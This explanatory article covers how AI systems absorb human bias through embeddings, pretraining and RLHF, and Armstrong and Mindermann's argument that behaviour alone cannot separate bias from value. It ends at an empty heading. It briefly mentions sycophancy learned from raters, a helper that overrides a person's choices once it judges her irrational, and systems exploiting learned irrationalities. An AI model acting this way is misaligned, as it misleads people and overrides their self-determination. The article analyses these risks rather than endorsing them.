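# Human bias inherited by AI systems, and whether it can be separated from the values they learn

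## How human bias enters a machine, and what counts as bias

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and hiring tools learn most of what they do from text that people have written, choices they have made and ratings they have given. All of these records contain human error and prejudice, and a system trained on them picks up some of both. The records also reflect what people value, which developers do want the system to learn. Anyone trying to remove the bias therefore needs a way to distinguish it from those values.

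### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, whereas one whose readings scatter around the true weight is only imprecise. In machine learning, the word has a related, neutral sense, which the online textbook artint.info defines as "the tendency to prefer one hypothesis over another". No program can learn without such a tendency, because many rules fit any finite set of examples.

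In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of rational choice. In a framing effect, for instance, patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon mentions a 90% chance of survival than when she mentions a 10% chance of death. This difference counts as a mistake only by a stated standard, and the usual one requires the same choice when the odds are the same.

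Social bias is a systematic difference in how others judge or treat people because of the group they belong to. It need not involve a statistical error. A program may correctly estimate that few carpenters are women, but it treats a woman unfairly if it rates her lower for a carpentry job because of that estimate.

### What ordinary text turned out to contain

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* how little a program needs to acquire such associations. They started from the Implicit Association Test, in which people quickly sort words into pairs of categories. If people sort faster with one pairing than with another, that indicates an implicit bias, which is a bias that appears in indirect tasks even when people answer direct questions fairly.

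The researchers replaced the human subjects with a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of about 300 numbers. An algorithm had computed the table from 840 billion words of web text by counting which words occur near each other, so words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. To score a word such as "programmer", they subtracted its average similarity to a set of female words from its average similarity to a set of male words. They then compared the scores of two groups of words and divided the difference by the spread of all the scores.

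Caliskan and colleagues found every stereotype they tested for in the word embedding. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 (32 human subjects had produced 1.35). European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly with the human ones, since the "subjects" here are words. Across 50 occupations, the strength of each occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among its American workers.

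Ordinary text was enough because the method doesn't rely on anyone stating a prejudice. It registers only which words appear together, and a habit too faint to notice on any single page adds up over billions of them. Compressing the counts into 300 numbers strengthens the pattern further; raw counts had given much weaker results in pilot work. A commenter on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan's Princeton CITP blog post about a draft of the work, observed that even an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it.

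Word frequency can confound the test, though. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reports that the test's scores for Black and White names correlate with racial animus across regions, but that the relative frequency of the names in the text explains all of these correlations. The result on names therefore deserves more caution than its effect size suggests.

In the blog post, Narayanan sorts the associations into prejudices, facts about the world (some of them the product of past injustice) and harmless commonplaces such as the one about flowers. He adds that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart. He would leave the machine's model of language alone and separately control how the machine acts on it. Somebody then has to decide which actions are acceptable, and they can't work that out from word counts.

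### Value, preference and choice

A value is what a person or group cares about and would stand by. A preference is a ranking of some options over others, and a choice is what the person does. For example, a father may care about being rested and patient with his children in the morning. When his wife asks him at dinner, he says he would rather watch one episode that night than three. At midnight he is in the middle of the third, because each episode starts automatically when the last one ends, and the streaming company's log contains all three.

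A recommendation system that learns from a log of someone's late nights will encourage more of them. William Brady, a researcher interviewed for Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), describes the same effect on social media. People are readily drawn to emotional, moral and in-group material, so a system that aims at engagement promotes it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and a planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the agent's goals into that policy. The father's log is a sample of his policy. The engineer will conclude that he values television over sleep if she assumes a perfectly rational planner, but she can conclude the opposite from the same log if she assumes a planner that gives in to defaults late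 at night. A theorem in this field shows that behaviour alone is not enough to determine which conclusion is right.

### One bias, followed through training

Chatbots go through several stages of training, and bias can enter or change at each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the usual sequence, in which a model learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, then learns from people's comparisons of answers. The belief that some jobs are for men and others for women is a useful bias to follow through these stages, because researchers have measured it at most of them.

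The distortion starts with what people choose to write about. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were scarcer in this text than in the workforce, so the text was also biased in the statistical sense. This is compatible with a correlation as high as the 0.90 found in 2017, because a correlation can be high even when women's share is too low across all occupations.

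In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict human-made text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. The model therefore copies how often people use particular words. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" four times in five on web pages, the best-fitting model gives "she" a probability of about 0.8. Pretraining also averages over authors, but only within a context, so the opening of a nursing journal article and that of a 1950s novel can get quite different continuations.

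Models sometimes exaggerate the biases in their training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) defines amplification as making certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than expected from the training data. In its classification experiments, this occurred mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict. That makes sense, since a model that can't reliably identify the category can use the group as a clue. Thaler and colleagues found slight amplification in OLMo 7B, the open language model trained on Dolma. Its output followed the proportions in the training text, but underrepresented women slightly more than the text did.

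Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a large set of requests. The model can pick up the assumptions in those answers as well as their style, but copying does not explain everything that happens at this stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted the newer OLMo 3 to write short life stories of workers in 15 jobs, without specifying the workers' gender. After instruction tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model. The gender balance of the instruction data does not account for this increase, because the data had only 7.7% more female words than male ones and its mentions of these jobs leaned male.

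The stereotypes also remained. Across all stages combined, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times higher than for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of the artist's. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 produced more women than American labour statistics show for nearly all the jobs the researchers screened, whereas its predecessor had produced too few. The two studies prompted their models differently, but their results are a reason not to assume that a bias keeps the same direction from one model to the next.

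Human ratings enter with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The raters' cognitive and social biases come in with their judgements, including a liking for agreement that can teach a model to flatter (researchers call this sycophancy). Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters prefer by giving each answer a score. The standard link between scores and ratings is the Bradley-Terry model:

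$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between them. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change these chances, so the comparisons show only which answer raters prefer, not whether either is good. If both answers contain the same stereotype, its effect on the rewards cancels out and the rating carries no information about it.

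Fitting one reward function to many raters averages their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a story with a female nurse to an otherwise identical story with a male nurse. The reward model then scores the first story about 0.4 points higher. The preferences of the other 40% only make that gap smaller.

The source of a reward model's biases is not settled. Developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, so it can inherit bias from both the ratings and the pretraining text. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models of several architectures all showed racial and gender bias after training on open rating datasets, and takes this as a sign that the bias comes from the ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to pretraining.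 The two claims are compatible, and the bias shared across architectures could also come from pretraining if they all started from similar web text.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, learns to produce answers that score well. A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the output at this stage. In the usual set-up, as Liu and colleagues explain, the developers maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this step. The developers also choose the penalty's weight. In the nurse example, if the earlier model wrote the two stories equally often and the raters' preferences stay the same, the best policy at a weight of 1 writes the nurse as a woman 60% of the time, which matches the raters. The figure rises to about 98% at a weight of 0.1, and to 100% with no penalty.

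### Mixed environments and the hope of cancelling bias

Most proposals for dealing with inherited bias change something in this sequence. One of the simplest is to train on mixed environments, meaning data drawn from many human settings, such as different cultures, languages, platforms and tasks. The hope is that the prejudices and blind spots of each setting differ enough to cancel out when the data is combined, leaving what people have in common.

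Averaging judgements across settings works like averaging repeated measurements. The judgement found in one setting can be written as v + b + e, where v is a value that all settings share, b is an error that they all share, and e is an error specific to that setting. If the specific errors are independent and centred on zero, their average approaches zero as more settings are added, but v + b remains. If the settings also differ in their values, the average blends those too, and the result may be a position that nobody holds.

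Research on people contains examples of both biases that could cancel when groups are pooled and biases that groups share. In a longer version of their paper, first posted in 2016, Caliskan and colleagues note that Koreans and Japanese tested in their own countries each find the other group less pleasant, so pooling the two might well cancel the bias. But African Americans show a weaker form of the same pro-European-American bias that European Americans show, so pooling those groups would only dilute it. Job stereotypes also seem to be shared, at least within English, and mixing sources that share a stereotype leaves it about as strong as before. When the team repeated its tests on an embedding built from Google News, the gender associations of job words correlated at 0.88 with those from the general web. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, likewise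 found consistent gender stereotypes across collections of children's and adults' language.

An overall bias score can also hide opposing biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that leading reward models scored sentences that go against a stereotype higher for race and religion, but scored stereotyped sentences higher for gender and occupation. These tendencies offset each other, so the overall score was near zero, but the bias could still harm a woman applying for a carpentry job.

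How far training can deal with inherited bias therefore depends on whether a learning system, or the people who build it, can tell bias apart from value. If the system learns from many human settings at once, it also depends on whether a single standard can emerge that people in all of them would stand by.

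## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate bias from value

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no system can tell bias from value just by watching what people do, however long it watches or capable it becomes. Without assumptions about how people go wrong, any behaviour is compatible with any values. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not solve this problem, because some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd. Somebody therefore has to tell the system what counts as a mistake.

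### Planners, rewards and Theorem 1

In the set-up of the argument, a person moves through a series of states. In each state she takes an action, and the action leads to the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, which stands for how much she values it. The planner p takes this function as its input and returns her policy π:

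$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner covers everything about how a person reasons, from forgetfulness and false beliefs to cognitive biases such as the framing effect. Any planner-reward pair (p, R) that yields her policy is a decomposition of it, and the observer must find a good one.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every state she could be in, and exactly how the world responds to her actions. Further observation would teach the observer nothing, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

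By Theorem 1, for any reward function R and any policy π, some planner produces π from R. The proof defines a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives, so this planner and R together are a decomposition of π. This works for every R, so the policy does not rule out any reward function. The theorem also establishes that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

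A helper that cannot identify someone's values might still hope to find a safe course of action. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017, in a paper on corrupted reward signals, how little safety is available, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over. The regret of the helper's policy h under a reward function R is the gap between the best total reward that any policy could expect and the total that h can expect:

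$$\text{Reg}(h, R) = V^*_R - V^h_R$$

Whatever policy the helper follows,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(h, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{h', R} \text{Reg}(h', R)$$

Some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake that any helper could make. Let R be the reward function under which that worst mistake occurs, and let M be the mistake's regret, which is the difference between the best and worst totals possible under R. Reversing every sign in R swaps the best and the worst. If the helper falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by M − x under −R, and one of those numbers must be at least M/2. The helper can't rule out either R or −R, since both are compatible with everything it saw.

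### Cake over fruit

Suppose Ruth eats lunch in a canteen where the cake is ready on the counter and the fruit takes ten minutes to prepare. She takes the cake every time. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

| Account of Ruth | Worth of cake | Worth of fruit | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Bring cake |
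| Values nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever it is worth | Nothing, or whatever is cheapest |
| Hates cake and plans backwards | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Bring fruit and keep her from choosing |
| Values fruit more but gives in to the nearer treat | 0.6 | 1 | Halves the worth of anything she has to wait for | Bring fruit, or have it ready at once |

If Ruth gives in to the nearer treat, the fruit counts for only 0.5 when she stands at the counter, so she takes the cake, which counts for 0.6. If a helper had the fruit ready, the fruit would count for 1 and she would choose it herself. If she instead plans backwards, she will choose the worse option however the helper arranges them. The helper would therefore take choices away from her, and not only at lunch. For example, it would hide her coat when she reached for it on a wet day.

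A helper that brings Ruth cake for a hundred lunches loses her no points if she values cake, 40 if she values fruit but gives in to cake, and 100 if she hates cake. Bringing fruit instead loses her 100 points if she values cake. The general bound also applies here. If each food's worth lies between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret at a single lunch is 2, when the helper brings cake worth −1 instead of fruit worth 1. No helper can guarantee a regret below 1, and one that tosses a coin between cake and fruit achieves exactly that. Without assumptions about Ruth, a helper cannot improve on that guarantee even after watching her eat for years.

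The usual error in practice is the one in the table's top row, mistaking a bias for a value. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on behaviour may make this mistake and then optimise for people's irrationalities, as a streaming service does when it treats what a father watches at midnight as what he wants on reflection. They add that a system that learned the irrationalities correctly would also have learned how to exploit people. Even a well-meaning helper has an incentive to override Ruth's choices once it believes that she is not fully rational, because it can usually get more of what it takes to be her values that way than by respecting her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism contains no notion of self-determination that would prevent this.

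### Why simplicity does not remove the absurd accounts

Most people would dismiss the backwards planner as far-fetched. Scientists routinely make a similar judgement when they prefer the smooth curve among the infinitely many that pass through a set of data points. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple decompositions would pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

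They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy perfectly and explain nothing about the person:

- In the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and always returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- In the greedy pair, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to all others.
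- In the anti-greedy pair, the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to the action that π takes and 0 to all others.

Applied to Ruth's whole life, the greedy pair is as strange as the others, because it implies that she wants everything she does, including locking herself out of her flat and misreading the bus timetable. It looks like common sense when applied to a single lunch, where it amounts to saying that she likes cake.

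All three are short for the same reason. Any decomposition contains the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. In the other direction, anyone who has a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to build a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the extra lines amount to "ignore the input and run this program". For the greedy pair, they check whether an action matches the program's output, and then search for the action with the highest score. With invented figures, if Ruth's policy takes a million bits and the extra lines take 500, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits, and no rival can fall far below a million. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Proposition 7, in which K is complexity and c a small constant:

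$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\leq\; K(\text{shortest compatible pair}) + c$$

A separate argument concerns the sensible decomposition itself. The negative of any planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does with a reward function what p would do with the reversed one. Giving −R to −p reverses the sign twice and produces the original policy, p(R). So if a pair (p, R) describes Ruth's real tastes and weaknesses, the pair (−p, −R), which reverses both her values and her planning, fits her behaviour equally well. It also takes almost exactly as long to write down, since it differs only by two minus signs. Choosing the simpler pair therefore can't reveal even whether Ruth likes or hates what she pursues.

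Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much. Penalising running time as well as length could count against the greedy pair, whose search has to consult the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy, and the other two pairs avoid the penalty if the planner may read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all states and the greedy pair in the rest.

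### Why more environments do not help

Researchers knew long before this argument that behaviour underdetermines reward, even when the agent makes no mistakes. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards would not change what is best for her, for example. A subtler ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out along the way. Suppose a traveller receives ten points on entering a town and pays ten points on leaving it. Every route through the town is worth what it was before, so her choices don't change. In general, one can take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r by

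$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and β is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting theorem: from an expert's behaviour in a single known environment, one can recover the reward only up to such a function Φ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the same difficulty through economics, where the unknowns include the agent's beliefs and patience as well as her rewards.

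Observing the agent in more environments resolves this ordinary ambiguity. If the town's exits change or some roads close, the rewards no longer cancel out, and different reward functions predict different routes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that watching an optimal agent under all possible dynamics is enough. But this result assumes that the agent is optimal. The observer can learn about the rewards from each new environment only because the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

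Without that knowledge, Ruth's choices in the canteen fit more than one explanation. Suppose an experimenter puts ready-cut fruit on the counter and Ruth now takes it. This doesn't prove that she valued fruit more all along and gave in to the nearer treat, because she may be rational and simply hate queueing. If a ten-minute queue reduces the value of fruit to her by 0.5, then fruit is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after a wait, less than the cake's 0.6, and 1 without a wait. Both explanations predict that she will take cake when she has to queue for fruit, and fruit when she doesn't.

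The two accounts still call for different help. When the fruit can't be ready in time, the helper should bring cake if waiting really makes Ruth worse off, but should make her wait for the fruit if her impatience is an error. A further experiment could distinguish these two accounts, but not every possible pair, because its result adds one more entry to her policy and Theorem 1 also holds for the longer policy.

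Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, makes the same point with an auction. A bidder offers more for chocolate after hearing a high random number and less after hearing a low one. This is anchoring, which psychologists count as a bias, but the bidder might instead enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. Armstrong then adds a possible effect of the words "sweet" and "sour" and constructs six planner-reward pairs that all produce the same bids. He argues that letting the bidder choose the number, to see whether he picks one that lets him pay less, looks like a decisive test only because the experimenter already assumes that people want money and spend it fairly sensibly.

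Later results on what behaviour can identify fit this view, because each positive one relies on an assumed planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average regret shrinks towards zero. This reveals the agent's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing more about its preferences. The researchers obtain guarantees about the whole reward function once they assume Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses many environments and assumes a form of limited attention, but still arrives at a set of possible utilities rather than one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*,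 Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the assumed planner.

Chatbot developers make such an assumption whenever they fit a reward model. Rewards are usually linked to ratings by the Bradley-Terry formula, which is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. It assumes that raters pick the better answer, apart from random errors. If raters favour longer answers out of laziness, the reward model counts length as something they value, because the formula has no term for laziness.

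### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no set of statements about what is the case implies a statement about what ought to be, unless one adds a further premise. Here the policy is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the further premise is an assumption about the planner.

Probability theory shows where the premise enters. To learn about R from a policy, an observer needs to know how likely that policy would be if R were true:

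$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last factor, P(p), is how probable the observer considers each planner before seeing anything, and the sum can't be calculated without it. Suppose an observer thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer cake or fruit, and gives an 80% chance that she is rational and a 20% chance that she grabs whatever is nearest, which is the cake. She is certain to take cake if she prefers it, but has only a 20% chance of taking it if she prefers fruit. After seeing her take cake, the observer should put the chance that she prefers it at 1/1.2, or 83%.

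If the two planners' chances are swapped, the answer is 56%. If the observer thinks a backwards Ruth is exactly as likely as a rational one, it is 50%, and the observer learns nothing from her lunch. Watching a hundred more lunches would not change any of these figures, because a grabber who prefers fruit takes the cake every day, just as a rational cake-lover does.

### How much of this is proved

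Theorem 1 and the regret bound are proved, but neither is deep. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' version and urged the researchers to emphasise simplicity instead. Another objected that existing methods perform well enough and come with guarantees, despite the known ambiguity. The paper acknowledges that these methods can do well on many well-specified problems. For example, a robot that learns to stack boxes from a competent worker can assume the worker is competent. The theorem matters when people make systematic errors and the learner has to do better than they do.

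The results on simplicity depend on the programming language. An object's shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between the languages, but a translator can be extremely long. One could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Ruth and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest number in a list, add at most c to a program's length. They rely on intuition for how small c should be. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest number takes a short loop. A language that made the sensible account very short would need built-in notions like "human weakness", so its designer would have supplied the missing assumption through the language itself.

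The size of c also matters because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so being "among the simplest" means little if c is large. The reviewer who wanted more weight on simplicity made this point in comments on the submitted draft. It is a fair complaint about the degenerate pairs, but it gives the sensible pair no advantage, because a large c also leaves room for a great many other absurd accounts.

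The claim that the sensible decomposition is considerably longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and the published paper labels it as one. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments. A sensible account of anchoring would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects each purchase, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, subjects disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

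These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, and the arguments don't establish the difference in complexity between them, which is what matters. Ruth's brain may really contain something like goals and an error-prone process for pursuing them. If so, the shortest program for her behaviour might be the sensible decomposition, and a program for any degenerate pair would have to include it and add a few lines. A search for the simplest account would then find the sensible one first.

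Armstrong answers that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, as the auction example illustrates. From the sensible pair, one can calculate how far Ruth falls short of her own values in every state, which gives a long and irregular list of her mistakes. The degenerate pairs give only a constant. A program that encodes both the policy and this list should be longer than one that encodes the policy alone, unless some short calculation derives the list from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation or shown that none exists, so the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

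The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would be only a few bits longer. A strict ranking by length might rank the sensible pair first, but that would depend on how the language handles minus signs, which is a poor basis for inferring what Ruth wants.

The argument might also prove too much, since physics has a similar structure. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could always write a degenerate "law" that merely lists everything that happens. Yet few people think that Occam's razor fails in physics. Armstrong replies that physicists want to predict events, including the results of future experiments, whereas the observer in his argument already predicts Ruth perfectly. Splitting her policy into values and errors is an extra step that no prediction can check. This reply is strong for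 prediction, but weaker if physicists also want to know what would have happened under other initial conditions, because they then also need the right split between laws and initial conditions.

### How people read one another's aims

People constantly infer each other's aims, and they often agree about them. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, since they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In *Three anchorings*, a later blog post, Armstrong notes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, rather than as a sign that people value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard.

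In *Normative assumptions*, another post, Armstrong tries to spell out some of the assumptions people share. One sign of error is regret, especially regret about the decision and not just the outcome ("I knew it was wrong when I did it"). Another is a change in behaviour for a reason that shouldn't matter. He imagines three auctions in which the same bidder's offers shift by the same amount. In the first, the cause is a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented the bidder, and in the third, the insult or compliment would be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the shift a bias in the first auction and perfectly rational in the third, with the second somewhere in between. Since the offers are identical in all three, his verdicts come entirely from a view about what people may reasonably care about.

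Social bias can also reflect either an error or a preference. Suppose a manager keeps shortlisting men over women with better records. He may want the best engineer and misjudge the women, or he may judge everyone correctly but want to work with men. Either motive could produce the same shortlists. A developer who trains a hiring tool on them and corrects for the gap between men and women has assumed either that the manager made an error or that his preference should not count. Both assumptions are easy to defend, but the developer can't derive either from the shortlists alone.

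Asking the manager doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and people lie, flatter themselves and fail to notice their own biases. Armstrong considers training a system on statements that others have labelled as honest or dishonest, but observes that the problem remains, since the labels are also human statements and reflect the labellers' biases. He still sees a use for asking, but would have people first choose the emotions and self-descriptions that matter and teach the system to recognise them before it interprets answers. This approach still relies on human judgements, but it makes them explicit.

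*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is Armstrong's fullest attempt to reconcile the theorem with everyday experience. He suggests that people evolved a kind of empathy machinery, much the same in everyone, that lets them guess each other's goals. Because it evolved together with those goals, it also predicts behaviour quite well, so a person's preferences feel like plain facts about them. An observer without this machinery could explain the same behaviour more simply by assuming that everyone is always fully rational. Armstrong writes that a superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly and would "not be wrong" to conclude that they are fully rational.

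A critic in the comments doubts this. He argues that a thermometer scale could give hotter objects lower numbers without making temperature a matter of interpretation. Likewise, the mirror-image pair would show only that the mathematics allows two labellings, and a person's preference for a happy life over pure agony would remain a fact about her. Armstrong answers that a generic outside observer would not see any specific preferences there, and that it is enough for people to recognise them in one another. The two disagree about whether preferences are objective, but not about what an engineer has to do. Even if Ruth's liking for fruit is as real as the temperature of her soup, a system that observes only her choices needs a rule relating them to what she likes, just as a thermometer needs a scale.

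### Looking inside the agent

If a liking is a real state of the brain, as the critic holds, examining the brain might reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, though her aims are opposite. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This helps only if the parts of the procedure really mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

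Armstrong gives an even simpler example, in which the observer knows the agent's whole program. A machine presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to button 1, and another press of the switch changes it back. Perhaps the machine values pressing button 0, and the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values pressing button 1, and the switch frees it from an unwanted task. Or perhaps the switch changes what it enjoys, and it is rational throughout. No further discovery about the machine would decide between these accounts.

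In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong describes a more complicated agent that prices a chocolate bar at £1 or £3. The price depends in one case on whether the bar contains nuts, and in another on whether a character in a film bought chocolate for a penny or for £100. One part of the agent builds a model of the question and passes it to another part, which names the price. The model includes the nuts but not the film, which affects the price by another route. If one assumes that whatever passes through the model is a preference, the taste for nuts is a preference and the effect of the film is a bias. Armstrong then designs a second agent that names the same prices but has the film in its model and the nuts outside it. Under the same assumption, the effect of the film is now a preference and the effect of the nuts is a bias. Examining the inside of an agent can therefore reveal differences that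 behaviour does not, but only if one first assumes what a preference looks like internally.

It is unclear how much one would have to assume to separate preferences from biases. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong lists candidate assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. A commenter is more hopeful and points out that dividing a program into reusable parts usually makes it shorter. For example, a description of a hockey match is shorter if it keeps each team's aim separate from its tactics, because only the aim has to change when the teams switch ends. A system looking for short descriptions might therefore develop the concept of a preference by itself. Armstrong agrees that this is worth testing, but suspects that the division that shortens the program most won't be the one that separates preferences from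 everything else. In his optimistic scenario, a system needs only a few assumptions to divide a brain into plausible parts and find the preferences among them. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many labelled examples would not separate them.

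## The view that human error can be modelled and removed

Several research groups have tried to build something close to Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few assumptions are enough to find a person's preferences. They accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but reply that nobody has to start from behaviour alone, because psychologists have documented for decades how people go wrong. People overrate what is close at hand, for example, and underestimate how long a job will take. The absurd accounts of Ruth's lunches depend on planners unlike any human being, so an observer who considers only planners with familiar human errors excludes them from the start. Further observation can then narrow down the accounts that remain.

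### A preference that reverses

Impatience is the error that researchers in this field have modelled most often. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward counts for less the longer a person has to wait for it, according to the formula

$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + k \times \text{delay}}$$

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1, and Ruth can have either a cake tomorrow, worth 6 points to her, or a restaurant meal in three days, worth 10. The cake counts for 6/2 = 3 and the meal for 10/4 = 2.5, so she chooses the cake. If both are ten days further off, the cake counts for 6/12 = 0.50 and the meal for 10/14 = 0.71, so she chooses the meal. Ten days later she faces the first choice again, and if she is free to change her mind she will take the cake.

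A consistent planner would not switch like this. Under exponential discounting, a person multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. The meal always comes two days after the cake, so the extra delay always reduces its value by the same proportion, and the person's preference between the two stays the same however far away they are. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting has this property. Unless Ruth's switch was a random slip, she therefore does not discount exponentially, whatever her discount rate.

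An observer can also use the two choices to infer what Ruth values. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1 but not what the cake and the meal are worth to her. Ruth takes the cake when it is near, so it must be worth more than half as much as the meal. She passes it up when it is distant, so it must be worth less than 86% (12/14) as much. Even without knowing k, the observer can conclude from the distant choice that she values the meal more. Someone who saw only the near choice and assumed Ruth was a patient planner would have concluded the opposite.

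All of this assumes that the value Ruth places on the cake and on the meal stays constant. Without that assumption, the observer could equally say that she made no error and her values changed, so that she cared more about the meal while it was distant and now cares more about the cake. If she switches every time, her values would have to change at the same distance each time, which seems contrived, but her choices cannot rule it out. The observer also has to assume that the discounting is an error and not something she values. Some people would say, after thinking it over, that enjoying today matters more to them than enjoying next week.

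### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

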